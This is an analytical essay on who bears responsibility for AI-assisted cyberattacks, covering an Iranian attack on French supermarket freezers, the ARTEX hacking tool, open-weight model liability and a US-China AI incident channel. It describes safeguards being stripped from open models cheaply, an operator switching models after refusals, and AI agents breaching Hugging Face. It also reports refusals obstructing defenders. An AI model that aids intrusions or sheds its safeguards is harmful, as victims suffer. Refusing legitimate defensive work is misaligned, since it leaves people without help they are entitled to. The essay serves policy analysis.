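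France treated the attack as both a crime and a hostile act. It summoned the Iranian ambassador and promised to seek European sanctions against those responsible. Paris prosecutors opened an investigation into organised cybercrime committed in the interests of a foreign power, and sought international arrest warrants for the unit's leader and two deputies. If the technical findings are correct, the legal link to Iran is simple, because the Revolutionary Guard is an organ of the Iranian state.

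New sanctions may not achieve much. The United States had already sanctioned two of the three men France named in 2024, according to UA.News' *France links attack on supermarket freezers to Iran*, and the attack happened anyway. Iran denied the accusation. Its foreign ministry said France was blaming outsiders for its own poor management of infrastructure, according to Báo Mới's *Mỹ cáo buộc mô hình AI Trung Quốc đứng sau các vụ* (2026). Strubel's testimony supports the complaint about poor security, but poor security does not excuse whoever carried out the attack.

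### The American claim and China's answer

Bessent made his claim in a speech at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank. "That was a Chinese model," he said, and he called Iranians using a Chinese model "probably the worst of all worlds". He did not name the model, and he spoke of 150 French shops, although France had counted about 700 sites. International Business Times' *Bessent Warns Of Dangers Of Chinese AI* (2026) noted that nobody had independently confirmed the claim.

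Bessent may still have had evidence. The United States had been at war with Iran since February, and its intelligence agencies could have seen the attackers using a model and wanted to keep their source secret. Somebody may also have garbled a briefing. The attackers had searched for exposed devices with FOFA, a Chinese-made search engine for internet-connected equipment, which is not an AI model. Nothing public shows whether he meant FOFA.

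Bessent used the claim to argue that Chinese models "are dangerous because they don't have guardrails on", The Straits Times' *Bessent ties attacks on French fridges to Chinese AI model* reports. Guardrails are a model's refusals and other restrictions on what it will do. He went further in a CNBC interview later that month, saying that any AI-based attack seen today originates in Chinese models and that America's best defence was to keep its own laboratories in the lead, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *Scott Bessent diz que ataques com base em IA vêm de modelos*.

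The broader claim is false. The operation that Anthropic exposed in 2025 ran on Claude Code, and OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Bessent had also been making the argument about American leadership before the refrigerators failed. In September he said that if China pulled away on AI, "nothing else would matter", according to The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race*. The French attack gave him a vivid but poor example, because a better American model would have protected a refrigerator with an outdated controller only if somebody had used it to find the fault and then replaced the controller.

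Bessent announced no punishment for China over the attack. He was about to travel to Asia with President Trump for talks with Chinese leaders on AI and other subjects. After Trump met Xi, Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. He added that the United States wanted to reduce risks without breaking ties.

On 28 October, before France had blamed anyone, China's Ministry of State Security, its main civilian intelligence agency, published an article about the attack. In it, the ministry asked what had made supermarket food spoil overnight and treated the attack as a lesson in protecting connected devices. It recommended using strong passwords, exposing industrial controllers less to outside networks and switching off unneeded remote access. Strubel had told the French Senate much the same a week earlier. The ministry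 is hardly a neutral adviser, since the United States reportedly considered sanctioning it over Salt Typhoon, but French shopkeepers could have benefited from its advice.

The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, replied to Bessent the day after his speech with *US uses French supermarket cyberattacks to smear Chinese AI* (Yin, 2026). The article quoted Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor, who said Bessent's remarks lacked public technical evidence and could become a pretext for holding back China's AI industry. The complaint about evidence is fair. Days before the attack, Reuters had asked the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning about hackers using Chinese AI. She said that China opposes cyber-attacks and fights them under the law, but also opposes spreading false information for political purposes.

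Anthropic reported that Chinese operators had used an American model in the 2025 operation, and it blamed the operators. When Bessent described Iranian operators using a Chinese model, he blamed both the operators and the model. If a model's nationality mattered in itself, the first case should have counted against the United States. Rivalry seems a better explanation, because it leads an accuser to emphasize whatever came from an adversary, whether the operators or the model.

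### How Chinese is a Chinese model?

Bessent had threatened Chinese model-makers before, for a different reason. On 21 July he said the government would examine prominent Chinese open-weight models for signs that their makers had stolen American companies' intellectual property, and could impose sanctions if they had, according to SiliconANGLE's *US Treasury Secretary Bessent threatens sanctions against Chinese AI model makers* (2026). A few days earlier the Chinese company Moonshot AI had unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that SiliconANGLE judged equal to the most advanced American ones. On 22 July Bessent added that the United States could also put offenders on the Entity List, a list of organisations to which American companies need a licence to export certain goods, as Güldoğan (2026) reported in *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*.

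The alleged theft works through distillation, in which a developer puts a very large number of questions to a strong model and trains its own model on the answers. Many American companies do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. Bessent objected to Chinese firms doing it covertly and on an industrial scale to models that belong to others.

On 8 September three American agencies, including the FBI, alleged that Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese companies had extracted "billions of tokens" (pieces of text, often parts of words) from Claude, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so the extracted text would be a small share of the training data. It could still matter a great deal, because developers can use a strong model's answers late in training to teach specific skills such as programming. The agencies said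 the Chinese government was potentially aware of the copying, but that would not show that it knows what Iranian hackers do with the finished models.

Account records are the best evidence of distillation, because they show who queried the original model and how many times. Traces in the finished model are weaker evidence. A Chinese model might call itself Claude because its makers trained it on Claude's answers, but the agents that collected data from Amap probably had another reason for using the name.

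If the allegation is true, a hacker who uses such a model benefits partly from American work. Bessent's two complaints are compatible, since a company could copy a model's skills without copying its refusals. But the copying would make it harder to blame the attack on the model's nationality. The US government would not be responsible for spoiled food in France just because some of the model's ability came from California. Likewise, the fact that a Chinese company did the final training does not by itself strengthen the case against the Chinese government.

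### Would the attack have worked without a model?

To show that AI contributed to the harm, investigators would have to establish that the attackers used a model. Unless a company hosted the model, the only records might be on the attackers' own machines, which American agencies would have to seize or hack.

Investigators would then have to compare the attack with what the unit could have done on its own. In 2023 the unit broke into controllers at American water facilities, many of which still had default passwords, according to Outlook India's *Shahid Kaveh* (2026). By June 2024 it had scripts for controlling industrial equipment made by Siemens and Rockwell, according to La Nouvelle Tribune. It evidently knew how to attack exposed machinery, although the Danfoss controllers may have been new to it.

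A model could have helped the hackers learn how those controllers work. Omri Segev Moyal, who runs the Israeli security firm Profero, thinks AI tools make such knowledge easier for attackers to get, according to the Israeli news site Ynet. The same article quotes Benoît Grunemwald of ESET, who says anyone can change a refrigerator's settings if the system is reachable from the internet. Both can be right if AI mostly saves time on a task that was already easy.

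The number of sites is weak evidence that AI was involved. If changing one shop's settings by hand takes five minutes, ten people could change 700 shops in about six hours. One person could do it with an ordinary script, because a program that works on one controller will usually work on others of the same type.

Timestamped records would be much better evidence. They might show that the hackers had failed to control a Danfoss unit, asked a model for help and succeeded an hour later. Researchers could also give the same controllers and manuals to two similarly skilled groups and let only one use the model. The model made a large difference to the harm if the group without it failed, but little if that group only needed an extra afternoon. The researchers would also need to test American models, because if those helped just as much, the attack would be evidence about AI in general and not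 about Chinese AI.

### Could the developer have prevented it?

In the American government's 2025 tests, a jailbroken DeepSeek model answered openly malicious requests far more often than American models did, which gives Bessent's remark about guardrails some support. But the hackers may not have needed to ask anything openly malicious. They could have asked how to force a defrost cycle on a particular controller, which a refrigeration engineer might also ask, and a model that refused such questions would be much less useful to engineers.

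A developer that hosts its model could also spot an account that asked about defrost settings and then tried to connect to hundreds of shops, and close that account. The developer of an open-weight model would have to act before release, by testing the model for hacking ability or declining to publish the weights. Even withholding the weights would have stopped this attack only if the hackers had no adequate substitute. Because Bessent did not name the model, outsiders cannot tell which of these measures its developer could have taken.

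China's government would be responsible only for its own part in the attack. Under Article 16 of the International Law Commission's 2001 articles, a state that knowingly helps another commit a wrongful act is responsible for that help. If Chinese officials had given Shahid Kaveh a model to help it sabotage French infrastructure, France would have a strong complaint. A Chinese company that releases a model to the public is not giving that kind of help, even if it should have been more careful.

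The response to the Hugging Face breach in July is an awkward case for anyone who judges models by nationality, because the attacking models were American and the company's staff analysed the attack with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Hugging Face mentioned GLM-5.2 in its disclosure of 16 July, five days before OpenAI's admission of responsibility became public, so its staff chose the model without knowing who had attacked them. International Business Times' *Washington Wants To Limit Chinese AI Models* (2026) wrongly describes them as turning to it after the admission.

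Hugging Face's staff had turned away from commercial models because the models refused their requests. Those refusals came from guardrails of the kind Bessent wants, and they obstructed the victim of an attack. Companies could reduce the problem by relaxing the restrictions for verified defenders, but verification takes time, and the staff needed to know what had happened to their systems.

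## Who is blamed when an open-weight model is altered and no state is behind the harm?

After an attack with an open-weight model, the developer has no logs like those that let OpenAI recognise its own agents at Hugging Face, and it cannot withdraw the copies other people run.

Suppose a company in Brask publishes a model that refuses to help with computer break-ins. A stranger retrains it to stop refusing and reposts it under a new name. Somebody else shrinks that version to run on cheaper machines, and a criminal downloads it and uses it against a hospital in Arden. The company in Brask knows at most how many people downloaded the original. The website hosting the altered version may have an email address for whoever posted it. The criminal's instructions to the model are stored only on his own machine. Arden's investigators might correctly work out from the model's answers which company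 first trained it, but that would not help them identify the criminal.

Altering a model can be cheap. In 2023 Pranav Gade and colleagues reported undoing the safety training of a version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from Meta, for less than $200. Attackers can avoid that expense by choosing a more permissive model, as at least one user of the attack tool ARTEX did.

### A tool its developer could not withdraw

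ARTEX is as hard to recall as published weights, although it contains no model. A developer using the name Autumn-27 posted it on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The Wall Street Journal has identified the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The stated purpose was to help companies test their own defences, and in September ARTEX won a contest run by the Chinese company Baidu, according to Realtid's *AI-attacker mot finansbolag och banker*.

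On 7 October the American security firm CrowdStrike linked ARTEX to thefts of customer data from South Korean banks. The next day ARTEX's developer ended public releases, opposed any illegal use and denied responsibility for it, as Goh reported in *Chinese developer makes ARTEX AI agent closed-source after Korean bank hack*. The GitHub page disappeared, but other users had already made more than 12,000 copies of the project, according to *Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine Lets Any Idiot Infiltrate Systems* (2026), an article on the partisan American website Freedom Bunker that cites the security firm Datadog. ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, has since claimed ownership of ARTEX and sells a commercial version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks.

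In its alert of 13 November, the FBI said that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used ARTEX since at least August against targets from banks to hospitals, and that copies were still spreading (Greig, 2026, *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at ‘machine speed’*). The alert did not name any government as the culprit (Soha, *FBI cảnh báo tin tặc lợi dụng công cụ AI ARTEX*).

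### Spies, thieves and perhaps one man

Investigators have found several unrelated groups using ARTEX. The table draws on Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026), iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, and Freedom Bunker.

| User | Reported activity | Link to a state |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0940 | Attacks on customers of the American software company ConnectWise | Microsoft calls it aligned with the Chinese state |
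| Vapor Panda | More than 200 organisations targeted, including foreign ministries; nine confirmed break-ins | CrowdStrike links it to China |
| Onyx Sleet and Pearl Sleet | Use of ARTEX, without published details | Microsoft links both to North Korea |
| Storm-3358 | Attacks on banks and other financial firms from Cambodia | None reported; Microsoft calls it financially motivated |
| Unidentified thief | Data on about 67,000 customers of South Korean financial firms | None reported; CrowdStrike thinks the motive was money |

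The South Korean case shows that even the last row is uncertain. CrowdStrike found that the attacker had asked Claude to write a résumé for a 26-year-old from Maoming, in Guangdong province. A man who answered a telephone number in the firm's report said he knew nothing about the matter and that somebody had stolen his identity, according to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools*. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Chinese AI tool linked to Korean bank hacks halts public updates* reported that Logpresso, a South Korean security firm, found signs that the suspect had belonged to a Chinese group that knocks websites offline for money. The suspect may therefore have had help, or he may be the wrong man.

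CrowdStrike concluded with "moderate confidence" that the attacker spoke Chinese, citing the prompts and the Chinese origin of ARTEX. The prompts are the better evidence, since ARTEX is open source and available all over the world, as Park Sang-won, the head of South Korea's Financial Security Institute, observed. Its origin may have been slightly stronger evidence in September, when the tool was new, than it is now that translated versions are circulating.

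South Korea handled the thefts mainly as crimes. Police and financial regulators opened investigations, and President Lee Jae Myung called for a strong response. China's foreign ministry said it did not know the case.

Other cases have been linked to ARTEX on thinner evidence. In the autumn, police in Seoul said they had caught seven people accused of stealing 8.2 million records from about 90 organisations. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* says the gang mostly used ARTEX. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seven arrested for using generative AI to hack 90 organizations* mentions only generative AI, and dates the first attacks to September 2025, ten months before ARTEX was released.

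### How "Chinese" spread from the tool to its users

Headlines presented these users as a single Chinese threat. Freedom Bunker announced a "Chinese-Built AI Hacking Machine" and mentioned the group in Cambodia only in the last paragraph. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* turned a moderately confident judgment about a language into a claim about nationality. The article itself referred to a "suspected" attacker, who also used Claude and Grok, both American.

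TechRadar's *Hundreds of copies of Chinese-made ARTEX hacking tools leaked online* was right about the tool's origin but wrong that it had leaked, because its developer had published it. The article also called about 1,500 installations "malicious". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ARTEX Offensive AI Tool Activity Far Exceeds Reported Campaigns*, the security firm Censys had counted 1,465 computers with an ARTEX control panel open to the internet, of which only 155 also ran another tool or system that Censys classes as a threat. Some of the rest may also belong to attackers, and others to people testing their own systems.

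IT-Online's *How autonomous agents are being carrying out attacks* (2026) reports that the Israeli security firm Check Point found 54% of the live ARTEX servers it could see in the United States, 18% in Hong Kong and 6% in mainland China. Nobody concluded from this that ARTEX was an American threat, and rightly. Attackers rent servers wherever it suits them, and they choose their models in much the same way.

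### Why the most common model need not be the most dangerous

The FBI also reported that Chinese models, especially DeepSeek's cheap Flash models, were the most common on ARTEX installations that attackers controlled. Whether this is evidence that Chinese models are more dangerous depends on how many harmless users run them too.

Suppose 1,000 people use ARTEX, 100 of them are attackers, and 70 of the attackers run a Chinese model. If 70% of all users run a Chinese model, then 700 people do, and 70 of them, or 10%, are attackers. Of the 300 people who run other models, 30 are attackers, also 10%. Knowing that someone runs a Chinese model would then not help an investigator judge whether that person is an attacker. The table shows how the result changes with the share of all users who run a Chinese model.

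| Share of all users who run a Chinese model | Attackers among them | Attackers among other users |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 70 of 400 (17.5%) | 30 of 600 (5%) |
| 70% | 70 of 700 (10%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |
| 85% | 70 of 850 (about 8%) | 30 of 150 (20%) |

The FBI's finding would fit any of these rows. The share among all users is probably high, because ARTEX is a Chinese tool and DeepSeek is cheap. But without a count of harmless users, nobody can say which row is most accurate.

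The finding may also rest on very few cases, because it closely resembles the result of Check Point's study, which found ten ARTEX installations whose owners had carelessly left their databases open. Chinese models dominated, but three of the ten installations had American models set up. Even if the ten were a random sample, the share of attackers with no American model could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%. Attackers who leave their databases open are probably also not typical.

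One episode in the same study is better evidence about guardrails than the percentages. An operator using Anthropic's Opus 5.5 ran into the model's refusals and switched to more permissive Chinese models, so the refusals worked but didn't stop him. *Deepseek 'AI of choice' for hackers, who use it to boost attacks*, in The Business Times, reports a similar view from TeamT5, the Taiwanese firm that studied hackers' use of DeepSeek. The firm thinks Chinese hackers prefer DeepSeek because it is low-priced, weakly guarded and easy to customise. It had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, a more powerful Chinese model, which it thought was too expensive for hackers to run. Price and permissiveness therefore seem to matter more than nationality, and both can change with the next release from any country.

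### When the tool came from Washington

In 2017 the United States was in the position China is in now. The National Security Agency had built EternalBlue, an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows, and had kept the flaw secret for years. Microsoft issued a fix in March. In April a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit, which it had somehow obtained. On 12 May attackers used it to spread WannaCry, a ransomware program that hit more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and made British hospitals cancel thousands of appointments. NotPetya used the same exploit in June.

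Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss of the exploit to thieves taking Tomahawk missiles from the American military, and said governments should report software flaws instead of hoarding them. President Putin cited Microsoft when he called American intelligence the source of the attack. The state-run China Daily argued that the United States should accept some of the blame. They were right that the NSA had made the exploit, though all three had reasons to blame Washington, since Microsoft had sold the faulty software and the other two spoke for America's rivals. Tom Bossert, the White House homeland security adviser, replied that the agency had not built the ransomware, which the culprits had assembled from several parts.

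The United States faced only mild consequences. Members of Congress proposed a law on when agencies must disclose flaws, but it did not pass, and in November 2017 the White House published the rules it used for such decisions. No state is known to have imposed sanctions on the United States over EternalBlue or claimed compensation. The United States blamed North Korea for WannaCry that December and charged a North Korean programmer the following year. When the White House blamed Russia for NotPetya, its statement did not mention EternalBlue.

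Washington bore more responsibility for EternalBlue than Beijing does for ARTEX or DeepSeek's models. The NSA, a state agency, built EternalBlue to break into computers, while a private engineer and a private company made the Chinese products, which have many lawful uses. If governments could distinguish the maker of EternalBlue from the people who used it, they can do the same here. China's critics can reply that thieves stole the NSA's exploit, whereas DeepSeek gives its models away on purpose. That is a reason to expect more of DeepSeek, but it does not make a Cambodian gang's thefts acts of the Chinese state. The Chinese groups that Microsoft and CrowdStrike named are a different case, because the operators themselves are alleged to have links to the state.

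### Who should answer for the harm?

The case against the operator is the simplest because he chose the victim and meant the harm, and most countries already have laws against theft and hacking. The seven arrests in Seoul, within about four months of the first complaint, show that ordinary police work can succeed even when criminals use AI. But an operator may live in a country that will not extradite him, and he is unlikely to be able to compensate a victim such as a hospital.

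Whoever removed the model's safeguards also acted knowingly, and a criminal who lacked the skill to remove them might otherwise have failed. But Hugging Face's staff needed a model that would not refuse their requests, and a person who publishes one may be helping defenders. Punishing every alteration would punish these people too, and would do little to stop a criminal who can remove the safeguards himself for $200.

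The original developer is often the only party that can be found and has enough money to pay damages. It can also test, before release, how easily others can undo its safeguards. But it cannot stop a stranger from committing a crime with the model years later, and fear of lawsuits could end open release and leave the technology to a few companies that rent out access. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a related complaint in November 2025, saying that people seeking "regulatory capture" were frightening the public to get open models banned, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees*. The attack under discussion was a poor example because it had run on Claude, a closed model, but companies that sell closed models would gain from strict rules on open ones.

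A website that hosts models or code can take down a dangerous file and may know who uploaded it. But it cannot easily tell whether an attacker or a security tester is using a copy, and removal often comes too late. Vapor Panda began using ARTEX on 17 October, nine days after the original was removed. Companies that rent out servers may be more useful, since they can shut down an attacker's server and keep payment records. More than half of the servers Check Point found were in the United States, where police can demand those records without asking Beijing.

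The best argument for blaming the government that allowed a release is that only a state can set binding rules for every developer on its territory. A government that ignored specific warnings about a model might have broken international law, depending on how far the duty of due diligence extends. But American companies publish weights too, and the US government has encouraged them to. If allowing publication made a state responsible for every later crime, the United States would be responsible for crimes committed with altered copies of Llama.

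On balance, the operator should answer for the attack, and the developer should answer for any reasonable precautions it failed to take before publishing the model. A developer would be at fault if it never tested whether its safeguards could withstand cheap retraining, but not if it ran those tests and chose not to release its most dangerous model.

### What lawmakers have proposed

California's legislature came close to such a rule in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care that neither the models nor altered copies caused catastrophic harm. Someone who altered a model would have taken over that responsibility only if they spent more than $10 million retraining it, so the developer would have remained responsible for a copy altered for $200. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. It would not have helped South Korea's banks anyway,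 because it covered cyberattacks only if they hit critical infrastructure and caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage.

European rules also use a threshold. Under guidelines that the European Commission issued in July 2025, a person who alters a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the alteration uses more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. This spares small firms that adapt a model for a specialty such as Finnish tax law, but it also misses the alterations most likely to help criminals, because removing refusals takes a tiny fraction of that computing power. The EU's revised product liability rules exclude free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free would usually escape those rules too.

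*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes shifting liability downstream when somebody removes a model's safeguards. This is fairer to developers, but the person downstream is the one investigators are least likely to find, so the victim may receive no compensation.

In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let victims sue AI developers much as they sue manufacturers. Under the bill, a deployer that substantially modified a system could be liable as if it were the developer. Foreign developers would have to appoint an agent in the United States to receive lawsuits, so an American hospital could sue a Chinese company without the US government having to accuse the Chinese government.

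If Australia created a crime of "failure to prevent" that covered published weights, a court would have to decide which reasonable steps a developer should have taken before release, because few such steps remain afterwards.

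## Can a hotline or neutral investigators keep an accident from being read as an attack?

Once OpenAI and Hugging Face compared evidence, they agreed within a day whose agents had caused the July 2026 breach. It helped that both companies were American and that OpenAI was already a Hugging Face customer.

Suppose the agents had spent the same weekend inside a Chinese ministry. Its technicians would have found stolen passwords and an intruder moving from machine to machine, as they would after a spying operation. If Washington had called it an accident, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it, because a guilty government would say the same. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, a research centre in Beijing, warns that rivals could easily misread AI-enabled cyber incidents as intentional escalation. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety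 talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how either government could assure the other that "a deliberate attack was not underway".

### The channel that Trump and Xi agreed to

The United States and China held official talks on AI in May 2024 but did not repeat them for more than two years, as Xiao (2026) complains in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. In May 2026 Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). On 20 September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed an alert system for AI incidents that could threaten national security (ABC News, *Bessent*, 2026). The proposal left out American controls on chip exports (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026).

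After the presidents met in Washington that week, each government published its own text. The White House fact sheet, which Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprints, announces a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". It also says the two leaders agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) has almost the same sentences but uses "AI" throughout and lists no agreement about the term. The Chinese text also records that the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication.

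The difference in terms probably reflects only Trump's preferred wording, but it would matter if officials argued over what the channel covers. Many researchers reserve "superintelligence" for systems far beyond human ability. By that definition, a mediocre agent that wiped a hospital's records would cause an AI incident but not an SI incident.

The presidents seem to have agreed on the idea and left the details for later. A week after the summit, the headline *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described the system as an American proposal.

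Bessent gave the fullest account in a speech in New York on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Each government would be able to alert the other quickly to a serious incident involving its own models. The Chinese state agency Xinhua's report on the speech, *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), mentioned the dialogue but not the channel.

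Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Global Times (2026) reported that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention the channel either. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported that the Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI and that neither side announced a major breakthrough. The United States had not yet published its own account. These early reports give no sign that the channel had opened.

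### Who would answer, and what would they do?

Two days before Shenzhen, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that no public statement specified who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what either side should do after an alert.

A duty to report AI incidents would work better if each government had to report serious incidents caused by operators on its territory, whatever model they used, because it can question those operators and seize their machines. Bessent's phrase about each side's "own models" ties the duty to whoever trained the model, who may have no link to the operator. If an American company's agent ran on a Chinese open-weight model and broke into a bank in Shanghai, the duty to report would apparently fall on China, the country where the break-in happened.

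It is also hard to choose who should answer the hotline. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* reports that in both countries, the people who know how to test advanced models often lack the authority to give orders, while the officials who have that authority lack the specialised skills. For example, a diplomat may be able to reach a minister at midnight but be unable to judge whether a log is genuine.

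A hotline call may also go unanswered. In February 2023 China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart on the day an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that Beijing seemed to view an AI dialogue mainly as a way to steady the wider relationship, while Washington treated it as a specialised matter of security and technology. A government that values a channel as a sign of good relations may be tempted to close it when relations turn bad, which is when an accident is most dangerous.

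More ambitious designs look unlikely for now. The industry analyst Paul Triolo has suggested a crisis mechanism in which the US and Chinese governments would define red lines around AI-enabled cyber operations, model theft and other dangers. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes this as more than one can reasonably hope for in the next phase.

### Negotiating and accusing in the same fortnight

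Bessent described the channel on 10 November and two days later blamed a Chinese model for the French refrigerator attack. On 16 November the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The presidents still met on 19 November. In a television interview on 20 November, Bessent welcomed the presidents' agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions and called Chinese models used in cyber-attacks "dangerous", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

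Blame therefore did not stop the two governments from cooperating, but this was an easy test. Bessent was speaking about an attack on French shops, accused a model and not the Chinese state, and announced no punishment. The channel, as described so far, does not require either side to give anything up. An attack on American hospitals that intelligence agencies traced to a Chinese operator would be a much harder test.

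The accusations may later discourage notices. Suppose a Chinese laboratory loses control of an agent and Beijing considers telling Washington. The American official who has done most to promote the channel has also said that every AI-based attack seen today comes from Chinese models. Beijing would have reason to expect him to cite its notice on television. An agreement to keep notices confidential for a fixed period, say 30 days, would reduce that fear, although leaks would be hard to prevent.

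### What a useful notice would contain

A hotline message works best when the other side can check it. On 8 June 1967, during the Six-Day War, Israeli forces attacked the American spy ship *Liberty*, in what Israel called a mistake. President Johnson used the hotline to tell the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, that American carrier aircraft were flying to the scene to investigate. Soviet ships were shadowing the American fleet and could see where the aircraft went. The Chinese government can't watch what an AI agent does inside a San Francisco laboratory, so a notice about an AI incident has to include a way to check it.

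| What the notice gives | What the recipient can do with it | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Times of the activity and internet addresses used | Find the intrusion in its own logs | Operator or hosting company |
| Machines entered, passwords taken, files left behind | Close the holes and check the sender's honesty | Operator |
| Whether the agent is still running, and how to block it | Limit the harm | Operator |
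| The instructions the operator gave the agent | Judge intent | Operator |
| The model's name and any alterations to it | Look for similar behaviour elsewhere | Operator or developer |

The first three rows matter most in the first hours and reveal little about how the model works. The instructions can follow later. Like the 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, the rules could accept an "assumed" cause and state that giving notice is not an admission of legal responsibility.

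A notice that an intrusion was an accident is much more credible if it arrives before the victim complains. Suppose a government thinks that 600 of every 1,000 intrusions from a rival are attacks and 400 are accidents. Suppose also that operators report 40% of the accidents this early. Attackers seldom send early notices, because a notice reveals an intrusion that the victim might never have found, so suppose they send one in 2% of attacks. The victim then receives 160 honest notices and 12 false ones, so an intrusion reported early has only about a 7% chance of being an attack. A notice sent after the complaint is much weaker evidence, since an attacker who has already been caught loses little by calling the intrusion an accident.

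The same figures show that a working channel makes silence more suspicious. Among the 828 intrusions without an early notice, 588 are attacks, so when no notice comes, the government's suspicion rises from 60% to 71%. This happens even when the other government is silent because its own companies have told it nothing.

### Could either government get the information?

At present, both governments might often have nothing to send over a hotline. Lee and Hedlin, in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, point out that no American federal law specifically requires AI companies to report safety incidents to the government. Bills to require this have stalled in Congress, and the voluntary accord that companies signed at the White House in September 2026 includes no duty to report to regulators and no deadline. Some states have reporting laws, but under California's the reports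 go to state officials, and large developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident. A rival that has found an intruder in its systems will not wait that long.

Delays can also begin inside the company. OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the Medicare breach and at least another 29 to tell Australia. A hotline between governments could have shortened only the second delay, and only if OpenAI had told Washington. Companies would have to monitor their tests more closely to shorten the first delay.

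China's government has more power over its companies, but Lee and Hedlin argue that it is not ready either. Several ministries and agencies share oversight of AI. Many of the best technical specialists work in private research institutes, which cannot demand access to a company's most advanced models or inspect its internal logs. But a government channel would remove one obstacle that a Chinese company faces with foreign investigators, because Beijing could approve the release of data itself.

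Neither government could learn much about altered open-weight models this way, because only the operator has the records. A channel can still help, for example by letting one government ask the other to seize a rented server before the operator wipes it.

### Investigators who answer to no government

A rival may doubt even a detailed notice if the only people who have seen the full logs work for the accused company or its government. Several researchers and companies have proposed independent investigators for cyber-attacks. *Stateless Attribution* (2017), by John Davis and colleagues at the American research organisation RAND, sets out the best-known plan, a Global Cyber Attribution Consortium of technical experts, academics and policy specialists, with no formal government representatives. It would investigate major incidents when victims asked for help and publish its findings with the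 evidence, so that others could review them. As of 2026, no such consortium exists.

Access to evidence is the most serious difficulty. A defence ministry will hesitate to show outsiders its compromised networks, and intelligence agencies will not hand over intercepted calls. The consortium would therefore work mainly from technical evidence, which seldom shows who gave an order.

Funding raises a related doubt. Microsoft sponsored the RAND study, and large technology and security companies are the obvious donors, but they sell to governments and make the products that attackers exploit. An AI version they funded might have to investigate its own donors. Kristen Eichensehr has instead defended a decentralised system in which many governments, companies and researchers make accusations and check one another's claims. This already happens to some extent and needs no new budget, but the accusers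 usually belong to the same few allied countries.

The accused state can also refuse to cooperate. This matters less for an accident, because an innocent operator gains by opening its records, as OpenAI did to METR and Redwood Research. The harder problem is convincing a foreign government that the operator has not edited them. Every day, a laboratory could give a neutral body a hash of its logs, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the logs. After an incident, the body could confirm that the laboratory had not rewritten its logs since. The body could not learn the logs' contents from the hash, but it also could not tell whether the logs were complete to begin with. An army running a secret operation would submit no hash, or the hash of a false log.

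### What the chemical weapons investigators managed in Syria

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) shows what neutral investigators can achieve when the accused state resists. A treaty established it, and its member states must fund it, so it does not depend on donors.

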